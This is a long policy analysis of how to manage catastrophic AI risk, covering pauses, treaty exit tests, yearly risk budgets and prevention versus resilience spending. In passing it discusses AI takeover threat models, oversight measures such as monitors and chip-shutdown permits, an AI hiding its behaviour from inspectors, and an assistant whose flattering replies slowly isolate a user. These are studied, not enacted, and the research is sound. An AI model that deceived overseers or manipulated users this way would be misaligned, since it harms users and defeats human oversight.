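The most effective rules move computing power into safety research early. The ceiling can backfire when research is weak, because a company has to stay just under it for a very long time. If companies obeyed both the ceiling and the 30-month limit, that alone would guarantee only that the chance of catastrophe stayed below about 77 percent.

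In Gan's scenario, a year's pause for safety work does the most good at the start, when the existing system is still fairly harmless. A late pause keeps a dangerous system running when little development remains for the safety work to protect. If stronger systems make safety research three times as productive and half of early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to pause moves to about halfway through the 18 months, though waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30 to 27 percent. Plan A puts its long pause near the top of Gan's scale, where the state hazard is highest. It relies on guarded data centres to keep that hazard down for years, and if the guards fail, the pause is the most dangerous part of the plan.

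### How much time current proposals buy

In November 2026 Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors, and announced that Anthropic would delay its next big training run by six weeks. Lifland's estimates of how much time such measures would gain are medians from a model, and Lifland describes the uncertainty about the longer waiting period as high.

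| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The estimate for the longer waiting period generously assumes it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The shorter waiting period is Anthropic's own experiment, and the estimate for it assumes the company continues it throughout the rapid phase of progress. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days because the company's other research would continue, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

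A waiting period is also the kind of rule in the last row of Gan's table. It slows development most near the end, when the systems in use are most dangerous, and it doesn't move any computing power into safety research. Lifland wants longer waiting periods. Gan's results suggest that they would help much more if companies also had to use more of their computing power for safety.

Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is that he does not think people are "just a year or two away" from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with help from AI. Gan's scenario, which uses the judgements of Lifland's own group, makes a single year look far more valuable than that, but the remaining 8 percent risk is not very small. By Gan's formulas, a second year of learning at the productivity bound would cut the risk to a little over 2 percent, but would miss the deadline by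 a year. Most of the risk left after that would come from the existing systems that companies kept running while they learned, so waiting even longer would barely help.

### Deciding that the danger is over

The planners have a test for ending the slowdown but no agreed way to apply it. In Plan A, people must be very certain that AIs are aligned before the slowdown ends. Scher and colleagues suggest that the ban might end once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and agree on methods that work for superintelligence, provided that there are strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project does the building. They leave the details open to debate, and none of these conditions specifies how much agreement is enough or who measures it.

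The draft treaty does settle who would decide. Amendments need the consensus of an Executive Council that begins with only the United States and China. Either country could keep the ban in force forever, and the two together could lift it over everyone else's objections. Other members may attend a review every three years and recommend changes, which the council can ignore. Requiring consensus is good protection against one impatient government, but not against both governments deciding to go ahead.

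Plan A has less procedure. The idea, in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, is that people "could learn what's scary and stop doing that". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that openness does not settle disagreements about what is scary. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China gives way. The critique argues that countries sign agreements to get something better than this, especially when a failed negotiation could end with each side destroying a large part of the other's economy.

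The Plan A side replies that the planners debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better proposal, and think that even muddling through with full transparency would improve on the present. This defence is reasonable for disputes about single training methods, because people can reverse a mistaken ban. It is much weaker for the decision to hand over control or build superintelligence, which may be irreversible.

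Evidence will not settle that decision easily either. Even if the hazard were 7 percent a year, a decade would have an even chance of passing without a catastrophe, so a quiet decade would be weak evidence of safety. Experiments help more, but researchers can safely run them only on systems too weak to take over, and the decision concerns systems strong enough to do so. Scher and colleagues point out that people would get only one chance to learn whether methods that work on the weaker systems also work on the stronger ones. In Plan A, much of the expert advice would also come from AIs, whose trustworthiness is part of what people are trying to judge.

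Meanwhile the treaty may collapse, which changes how much certainty the regime can afford to wait for. Binder's formula can be extended to include this. Let c be the yearly chance that the treaty collapses and R the chance that the race that follows ends in catastrophe. As before, m0 is the background hazard and s is the fraction by which safety work cuts the launch risk each year. The world should then stop waiting when the launch risk has fallen to

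x = (m0 + c × R) / (m0 + c + s)

With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, and the AI Futures Project's 75 percent for an uncontrolled race, the formula gives these launch risks:

| Yearly chance that the treaty collapses | Safety work cuts launch risk by 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.2% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 3% | 18% | 4% |
| 10% | 38% | 13% |

A collapse rate of 3 percent a year roughly matches the thirty years that the START treaties lasted, and 10 percent matches the group's fear that Plan S would last about a decade. If the treaty is that fragile and safety research is slow, the best policy is to go ahead at a 38 percent risk of catastrophe. Plan A can meet its own test of being very certain only if the treaty is sturdier than the group expects or safety research is much faster than 10 percent a year. The group is counting mainly on faster research,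 with AIs doing most of it. The plan to destroy the chips if the treaty fails could also help. If it halved the danger of the race that followed, the 38 percent would fall to 19.

To use the formula, officials would also need to know the launch risk and the pace of safety research, and at present they know neither. This lets a government that wants superintelligence choose optimistic figures, while one that fears it can demand proof that no researcher could provide. Fixing the tests in advance would limit both temptations, but the people writing them would have to guess what they will need to know about systems that do not exist yet. If nobody ever passes the tests and the treaty holds, inspectors will keep counting chips, and a regime meant to be temporary will become permanent.

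## Keeping risk low every year without expecting an end

Some people would make those inspectors' jobs permanent from the start. They doubt that any act, treaty or trustworthy machine will end the danger from AI, so they would decide how much risk humanity can accept each year and build institutions that can keep the risk within that limit.

### Many developers, many models

An exit has to hold against everyone who might build a dangerous system, including companies not yet founded. Nuclear weapons began as government projects. AI involves a much broader set of actors, especially private companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026). The risks also come from how capabilities, institutions and infrastructure interact, so rules designed for one kind of weapon are a poor fit for AI.

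In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for a bomb. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was feasible only because of that bottleneck, and it still took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation. AI's core methods are public, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. Plan A treats advanced chips as a physical bottleneck, but even its planners expect that to stop working eventually.

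The danger also returns with each new model. Inspectors who have found one model safe know much less about the next, which may have abilities its developers did not expect. In Gan's terms, every gain in capability adds step hazard, and nobody has shown that the gains will stop. Yudkowsky concludes from much the same facts that somebody has to stop everyone else. People who expect permanent management doubt that anyone could keep everyone else stopped for long.

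### Harm without a decisive event

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the usual picture of AI danger the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Kasirzadeh also describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions from AI, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs, interact over many years. They weaken markets, democratic institutions and public trust until a fairly modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

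Accumulated damage can raise the yearly hazard even if shocks become no more frequent. Suppose a severe shock comes once every twenty years on average, and a healthy society has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing for good when it does. The yearly hazard is then 0.005 percent. If decades of small damage raise the chance of collapse to 1 in 20, the hazard rises fiftyfold to 0.25 percent a year, even though no single year may have looked catastrophic. Making the next AI model safer would not undo the damage. However, Kasirzadeh describes a path to catastrophe without estimating its probability, and leaves open how anyone would recognise the critical threshold.

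Slow harms are hard to detect even in one person. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is supportive and contains nothing forbidden, so a reviewer who checks the replies one by one would pass them all. Over many sessions, though, the user may find it harder to consider any other explanation. If the user becomes more isolated, the assistant might have caused it, or the user might have turned to the assistant out of loneliness. The paper presents this as a scenario to investigate and notes that repeated use can also help people.

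*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow catastrophe that needs no final shock. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems depend on human work. Companies produce what people want because people have wages to spend. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP.

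If AI does most of the work, that dependence ends. Companies that keep humans closely involved lose business to those that don't. Workers stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes AI more likely to take them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, while the companies earning those profits can spend them on influencing laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people remain well off but lose their say over the economy's direction. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

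All this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, so McAleese's aligned superintelligence would have to do much more than obey to end the danger. But Kulveit and colleagues also write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" to stop the process, which is a problem for permanent management too. Someone who hopes for an exit could reasonably answer that only a superintelligence on humanity's side would be strong enough to reverse it.

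### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden superintelligence. *AI as Normal Technology*, which they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the best-known version of this view. By "normal" they do not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They later had to explain, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that the word does not mean mundane or predictable either.

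Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and adopting those products, and they argue that adoption takes decades. Electric motors brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years, because mistakes on the road are dangerous and developers had to expand each trial cautiously. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks come mainly from its use, so institutions should have time to respond to most of them.

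Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route to a loss of control into two steps. First, AI systems gain power as they become more capable. Then people lose control of them. Researchers who fear superintelligence mostly assume that the first step will happen, and try to align the powerful systems that result. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining that much power. Under their approach, a company would give an AI system only the access it needs for its task, and trust it with more important work only after it had proved reliable on less important work. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI.

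They do not claim that this work will last forever. They compare looking further ahead to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They also consider catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that category and the claim that people can control AI without aligning it. Its objection to the category is good, because an unknown risk may be large, and by the time a society knows how large, it may be too late.

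In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan separate their economic argument from their argument about safety. They note that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt a technology, so their case on misuse depends on defenders keeping up. They point to software that searches for security flaws far faster than any unaided person, which has been free for years and which defenders came to rely on. They admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful.

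### What 2026 changed

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected "fast takeoff" and saw no need to plan beyond the gradual world they described. In a July conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said their framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate AI research. He said people should take that possibility seriously, though he was not "particularly losing sleep over it".

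In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in November. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think people and organisations will change more slowly. They want to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement so that society gets early warning of it.

The evidence so far is mixed. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, draws on two case studies. It reports that agents had made clear progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, but that expert reviewers rejected the papers agents produced in open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

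By contrast, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an estimate by the AI evaluator METR. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic, which had commissioned the report, removed the most useful evidence from the published version.

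These findings are compatible, because AI can greatly speed up a research team before it can write a good paper alone. They matter for managing risk even if no sudden leap comes. If progress doubles in speed, AI will advance as much in the year a regulator takes to write a rule as it used to in two.

### A yearly risk budget

A planner who thinks catastrophe is a real possibility needs to know how much danger is tolerable. Suppose a society will accept at most a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over a century. By the hazard formula, it can afford a total of H = −ln(0.90) = 0.105. Divided evenly over 100 years, that is about 0.1 percent a year. The budget shrinks as the period grows:

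| Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe | Over 30 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35% a year | 0.1% a year | 0.01% a year |
| 1% | 0.03% a year | 0.01% a year | 0.001% a year |

All developers share this budget. If ten companies each release four models a year, each release can carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 40,000, even if the models already in use add no danger. One month at the ceiling in Gan's scenario would use up nearly half of the century's budget, which is defensible only if the emergency will soon be over.

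A one-off gamble with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe uses up between nine and ten years of the budget, and one with a 3 percent risk uses up 29 years. The 19 percent launch risk from Bostrom's example uses up exactly two centuries. A launch might make up for this by removing later danger, but someone who expects the danger to continue has little reason to count on that.

### A hazard that keeps falling

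Keeping the annual risk of catastrophe low but constant would still not save humanity in the long run. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent in the first century, 63 percent within 1,000 years and over 99 percent within 5,000. Humanity can avoid catastrophe indefinitely only if the annual risk keeps falling fast enough.

Ord's example in which risk falls by a tenth each century works this way, and the same calculation is possible on a human timescale. Let the hazard start at 1 percent a year, ten times the budget above, and halve smoothly every decade. The total for all time is

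H = 0.01 × 10 / ln(2) = 0.144

which means a 13 percent chance that catastrophe ever happens. Half of the total hazard comes in the first decade. The result depends heavily on how quickly the hazard halves:

| Hazard starts at 1% a year and halves every | Chance of catastrophe in 100 years | Chance it ever happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7% | 7% |
| 10 years | 13% | 13% |
| 20 years | 24% | 25% |
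| 50 years | 42% | 51% |
| Never | 63% | certain |

Halving the hazard every decade would be hard if AI kept improving. Suppose new capabilities would double the hazard every two years if nobody strengthened the safeguards. Over a decade they would multiply it by 32, so the safeguards would have to cut it 64-fold to leave it at half its starting level, and then do the same in the next decade. Keeping the risk low becomes much easier if capabilities level off or if each advance also improves the defences.

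After about 130 years on the ten-year schedule, the hazard would fall to McAleese's figure for natural dangers. This would count as an exit only if the hazard stayed that low without the inspectors.

### Work that starts again each year

A crash programme can borrow experts from universities and send them home afterwards, but a permanent inspectorate has to replace its entire staff every few decades. Most recruits will have no memory of the accidents that led to its rules. If people stop training for work that they expect AI to take over, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the inspectorate may struggle to find recruits. It therefore needs its own training programme and steady funding through the quiet years, when its work looks least necessary.

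Audits would also have to recur. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest examining systems before release and at intervals afterwards, while monitors watch for unexpected behaviour and automatic circuit breakers stop any system that crosses a safety threshold. They want regulators to have real penalties. They think the self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. With social media, harms were hard to trace to a particular product, and regulators were slow to act. A permanent inspectorate would probably do better with harms like those from self-driving cars than with harms like those from social media.

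Incident reporting is supposed to reveal the problems that audits miss. The AI Incident Database relies on news stories, so it misses incidents that journalists never hear about. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend compulsory reporting of adverse events and legal protection for whistleblowers. Even complete reporting would miss harms that build up slowly without a distinct incident. Li and colleagues want researchers to track how AI is used and how it affects people and institutions over time. A government worried about gradual disempowerment could also publish labour's share of national income and the share of its own revenue that comes from wages each year.

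Managers would want most decisions to be reversible, since they expect to make mistakes and to be around to correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow this idea from software design, where an undo command lets people keep control of a highly automated system. Requiring reversibility would rule out the handover in Plan A, because people can no longer correct mistakes once AIs have final control.

### One lapse can be final

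People who hope for an exit raise the serious objection that a permanent regime has to work every year, under every government, through wars, recessions and long uneventful periods. If the hazard were zero in 99 years of a century and 10 percent in the other, that one year would use up the whole century's risk budget. Airlines became safe by studying crashes, but people could not learn from an extinction in the same way because no one would survive it.

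Governments' records are not encouraging either. In the May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the American federal government is not known for competence at the lawmaking, funding and coordination their approach requires. Scher and colleagues also warn that methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on stronger ones.

Another part of the objection is that a yearly limit is useless if nobody can measure the hazard. An inspectorate relying only on the historical record would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that the hazard is below 0.1 percent a year. Until then, it could report each year that the hazard was within the limit and be badly wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, arguing that estimates of AI risk are based on neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model, and that forecasters' figures often differ by orders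 of magnitude.

A manager can reply that inspectors should count warnings, such as serious losses of control, instead of catastrophes. If one serious loss of control in a hundred would grow into a catastrophe, a limit of 0.1 percent a year on the risk of catastrophe allows one such incident every ten years on average. Five in a decade would be a clear sign that the risk was above the limit. But the one-in-a-hundred figure is a guess until somebody has studied many incidents, and a system that hides its behaviour might give no warning. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and think people have an advantage because people can examine a system's internal workings.

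They also recommend measures that do not require a probability estimate, such as early warning systems and funding for research on risks, because these help across a wide range of possible dangers. An inspectorate could adopt them without knowing whether the hazard was 1 percent or 0.01 percent, but it still could not tell when it had done enough.

The exit view depends on quantities that are even harder to measure, such as the launch risk of a system nobody has built, and its planners' errors are more dangerous. If an inspectorate believes the hazard is 0.1 percent a year when it is really 1 percent, and takes five years to notice, it exposes the world to a total risk of about 5 percent. A developer who launches at an estimated risk of 3 percent, and is wrong by the same factor of ten, exposes it to a risk of 30 percent.

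Not every lapse has to be fatal, either. If four independent safeguards each fail in one year out of ten, all four will fail together about once in 10,000 years. But if a budget cut, or a flaw in one AI model that all four rely on, disabled them together once a century, the danger would be about a hundred times as high. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about many products sharing the same model applies to safety tools as well.

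Layers of protection work best against failures that people can notice and contain, and they offer much less protection against a system that could defeat every layer on its first attempt. If such a system is possible, and nobody knows how to make it trustworthy, permanent management has to include stopping everyone from building it. In practice, that would look very much like MIRI's treaty, but without the expectation of ever lifting the ban.

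## How the expected duration changes spending on prevention and resilience

Even a good inspectorate will miss some incidents, so a society also has to decide how much to spend on limiting the damage. Prevention makes an incident less likely, for example when inspectors stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Resilience limits the harm from an incident and speeds recovery, for example when generators keep a hospital running after an attack on the power grid. How much to spend on each depends partly on how long the danger is expected to last.

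### When a programme earns back its cost

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year of an AI incident that costs 100 units. A resilience programme costs 10 units to build and 0.2 a year to maintain, and it halves the loss from an incident. It saves 1 unit a year on average, or 0.8 after maintenance, so it pays for itself in 12.5 years. After the building cost is subtracted, the programme loses 6 units if the danger ends after five years and gains 30 if it lasts fifty.

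If the society could instead buy the same protection one year at a time for 0.5 units, with nothing to build, it would gain 0.5 units a year from the start.

| Danger lasts | Gain from the lasting programme | Gain from buying protection yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | −6 | 2.5 |
| 12.5 years | 0 | 6.25 |
| 50 years | 30 | 25 |

The lasting programme becomes the better choice only if the danger lasts more than 33 years.

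Someone who expects a long danger should favour lasting assets, whether for prevention or resilience, over spending that has to start again every year. The example doesn't show that a long danger favours resilience or that a short one favours prevention, because an inspectorate that cost the same and halved the chance of an incident would earn exactly the same returns. Some forms of prevention also last longer than some forms of resilience, as a register of advanced chips can last for decades while a stockpile of drugs expires.

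Some lasting programmes can also pay for themselves when the danger from AI is short-lived. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, points out that stronger biosecurity also protects people against natural diseases. If the programme above also prevented 0.4 units a year of losses from ordinary epidemics and power cuts, it would earn back its cost in 25 years even if the danger from AI ended after five.

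### Discounting and ageing

Economists usually value a future benefit less than the same benefit today. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the programme takes nearly 16 years to earn back its cost, and its gain over fifty years falls from 30 units to about 11. At 5 percent it takes nearly 20 years, and at 8 percent or more it never earns back its cost.

A yearly chance of extinction lowers the value of a long-term programme in the same way as a discount rate, because nobody would be left to benefit from it after extinction. In the earlier example with six careless developers and a 47 percent chance of catastrophe every year, a programme that cost 10 units would return about 1.3 units on average. So people who think extinction will very likely come soon have little reason to build for the long term, even if the danger has no natural end.

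Protection also becomes less effective as AI improves. Without discounting, a programme that loses 3 percent of its effect each year takes about 17 years to earn back its cost, while one that loses 5 percent a year never does, even if the danger lasts forever. Clean indoor air helps against any airborne germ, so it should lose its effect slowly. A filter trained to recognise one model's fraudulent emails may be useless after the next release.

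### Societal adaptation

Prevention also becomes less effective over time, especially when it depends on limiting who has a capability. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that OpenAI spent at least an estimated $4.6 million on computing to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. By 2022 another company, Mosaic, said it could match GPT-3 for one-tenth of that sum. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3. A government that tried to control everyone with a given capability would eventually have to supervise individual citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable.

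They therefore urge governments to put more work into societal adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from an AI capability after it has spread. They divide this work into avoidance, defence and remedy. To protect a power grid from AI-assisted attacks, for example, states could agree to prosecute attackers, which might deter some of them. Grid operators could use AI to find and patch weaknesses. Cities could practise restarting the grid, and hospitals could install backup power. In this report, deterring attackers counts as prevention and backup power counts as resilience.

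Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" more broadly, to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting. Such a society repeatedly identifies new risks, chooses responses, and measures whether they worked. This capacity may be the most valuable asset if the danger lasts a long time, because it lets people replace outdated protections. But like the inspectorate, it needs staff and money every year.

Nobody has shown that such programmes would halve the losses from AI incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes ways to measure how well a society could withstand the shocks that forecasters expect, but the usefulness of a good score would depend on whether they had forecast the right shocks.

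### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to develop protective technology faster than dangerous technology. He calls this d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he imagines a new virus appearing in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and people carry testers that can detect the virus after a software update. About 60 percent of people wear masks when the testers beep and stay home if infected, which is enough to end the outbreak within two months without compulsory measures.

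Buterin wants defences that work without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". Such defences suit someone who expects the danger from AI to need permanent management, because good leaders may not stay in power. A pivotal act, by contrast, depends on trusting the people who carry it out.

The objection Buterin found most compelling is that there may not be enough time. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, people can't build all these defences in time. In the example above, a programme only earns back its cost if it starts working at least 12.5 years before the danger ends. If the danger lasts twenty years, starting now gains 6 units, while starting ten years late loses 2. Waiting for a crisis can also make protection impossible to buy. In an Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh recalled that governments had plenty of warning from SARS, Ebola and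 other outbreaks, yet many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and tests in early 2020.

Buterin answers that governments could buy time. He would start with legal liability, including for owners of equipment that an AI takes over, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies all signed a weekly permit. The permit would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own military. He calls these measures stopgaps because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

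In this plan, temporary prevention gives people time to build defences that provide lasting resilience. It works only if they use the time that way. Buterin thinks a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work, but a society that paused and then relaxed would have borne the drawbacks of the delay and gained little.

### Harm beyond repair

Measures that help a society recover, such as backup generators, are useless after extinction. Leigh's lecture illustrates this with the standard economic formula for welfare over time. In that formula, a war or recession lowers consumption for some years before it recovers, while extinction permanently sets a survival term to zero. Recovery measures are also useless after a permanent loss of human control, because people who have lost control for good cannot organise a recovery.

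The best mix of prevention and resilience therefore depends on how much of the expected loss comes from incidents that people could recover from. Suppose a society has 20 units to spend. Every 10 units spent on prevention halve the chance of all incidents. Every 5 units spent on resilience halve the damage from recoverable incidents and do nothing about the rest. If r is the recoverable share of the expected loss, the best amount to spend on resilience is

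5 × log₂(r / (1 − r))

within the limits of the budget.

| Recoverable share of expected loss | Spend on resilience | Spend on prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 0 | 20 |
| 60% | 3 | 17 |
| 80% | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 16 | 4 |
| 95% or more | 20 | 0 |

Although resilience is twice as cost-effective as prevention against the losses it can affect, it gets no funding until those losses make up more than half of the total. This share is measured by the size of the losses, not the number of incidents. If 999 in 1,000 incidents cause losses of 100 units each and the last one causes a loss of a million, people can recover from almost every incident, but those incidents account for only 9 percent of the expected loss. In this model, the whole budget should go to prevention.

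Disagreement about how much of the harm could be repaired probably explains more of the disagreement about resilience than duration does. People who hope for an exit often fear a single decisive event, such as an AI takeover, so they think most of the expected loss would be irreparable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long series of smaller harms from misuse and careless deployment, most of which people could repair. The two sides would choose different budgets even if they agreed on how long the danger would last.

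But the recoverable share isn't fixed. If smaller harms can add up to a permanent collapse, as Kasirzadeh suggests, repairing the damage between shocks would also help prevent an existential catastrophe. Pandemic defences could keep an engineered disease from killing enough people to end civilisation. Neither would do much against a superintelligence that could anticipate and defeat human defences.

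### A competitive advantage

Free-riding makes both prevention and resilience hard to fund. Leigh explains that if one country lowers the risk of extinction, every country benefits, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Jackson offers governments a more selfish reason to invest in resilience, at least against smaller incidents.

Jackson's argument starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of normal accidents. In a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly, some failures will combine in ways nobody foresaw, however good the safety devices are. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents a regular part of life. A country's gains from AI would then depend on the losses it avoids as well as how early it gets the technology. He compares developing advanced AI to a sprint and living with it to the marathon that follows.

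In Jackson's illustration, the second country to use advanced AI is more resilient and loses 5 percent less to accidents than the leader. It eventually overtakes the leader, and does so sooner when accidents are more damaging. Suppose AI brings each country 100 units of benefit a year and the leader has a five-year head start. If the leader loses 90 units a year to accidents, it keeps 10 while its rival keeps 14.5, and the rival's total catches up about 16 years after the leader started. If the leader loses 50 units a year, catching up takes 105 years.

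This is a good argument for resilience when the danger is long and damaging, but it assumes that the leader never learns to reduce its own accidents and can't use its head start to dominate everyone else. Aschenbrenner expects that the leader can dominate. Jackson sets aside extinction and other extreme cases, and says his paper is not an argument against prevention.

Many of his recommendations would be useful whoever won the race. Companies could limit how many orders an AI agent can place in an hour, so that one mistake is not repeated thousands of times. Power companies could keep the equipment and skills to run the grid by hand. Data-centre operators could learn to shut down one customer's misbehaving AI without cutting off everyone else. Manual grid controls would be expensive to maintain and would look wasteful in any year without an incident, so they would be easy to cut if people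 expected the danger to end soon.

### How much would be worth spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much people should spend on reducing that risk for the benefit of people already alive. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of US GDP per person. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States faced a death rate of about 0.3 percent and gave up about 4 percent of GDP.

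In his main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and the danger comes once, ten years from now. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year until then, which cuts the risk to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
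|---|---|---|
| Main example | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Future people count as much as one more present-day population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

With more time before the danger comes, people should spend less each year but more in total. The total is about 85 percent of one year's GDP if the danger comes in five years, and about 204 percent if it comes in twenty.

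Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari praised the paper as "admirably bold" but noted the huge uncertainty about its inputs. The most important input is how much spending can reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

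This model describes a one-time exit, since people who survive the one dangerous moment face no further risk from AI. Someone who expects permanent management can't use it to justify spending 15.8 percent forever, because the calculation depends on paying for a limited time to remove a single risk. The model also covers only extinction prevention, so it doesn't justify the same spending on recovery from smaller incidents.

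Its broader lesson is that large budgets can be justified without much concern for future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on catastrophic risks than governments now do. They also argue that democratic governments can't base policy on the value of the far future, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

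### What funders have committed

Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones told the school that the right amount to spend was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The largest commitments come from OpenAI and its foundation. In March 2026, Taylor said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, but that sum also covers medical research, jobs and community programmes. The foundation has promised $25 billion over a longer period for curing diseases and AI resilience combined. Even if all $25 billion went to resilience, it would equal about one month of spending at an annual rate of 1 percent of US GDP.

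A few months later the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, according to *Resilience in the age of AI* by Zaremba, who leads the programme. Zaremba calls resilience "a permanent discipline" and compares it to the building codes and fire departments that made cities safer. The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The model safety work would count mainly as prevention in this report, so the $130 million covers more than resilience.

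In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to the cyberdefence of essential services, starting in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The help consists of AI tools, training and technical support. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also uses Buterin's term "defensive acceleration" to describe its offer of access to a biology model for vetted developers and US government partners.

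The British government is putting £100 million into an AI biosecurity laboratory. Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits and model access rather than cash.

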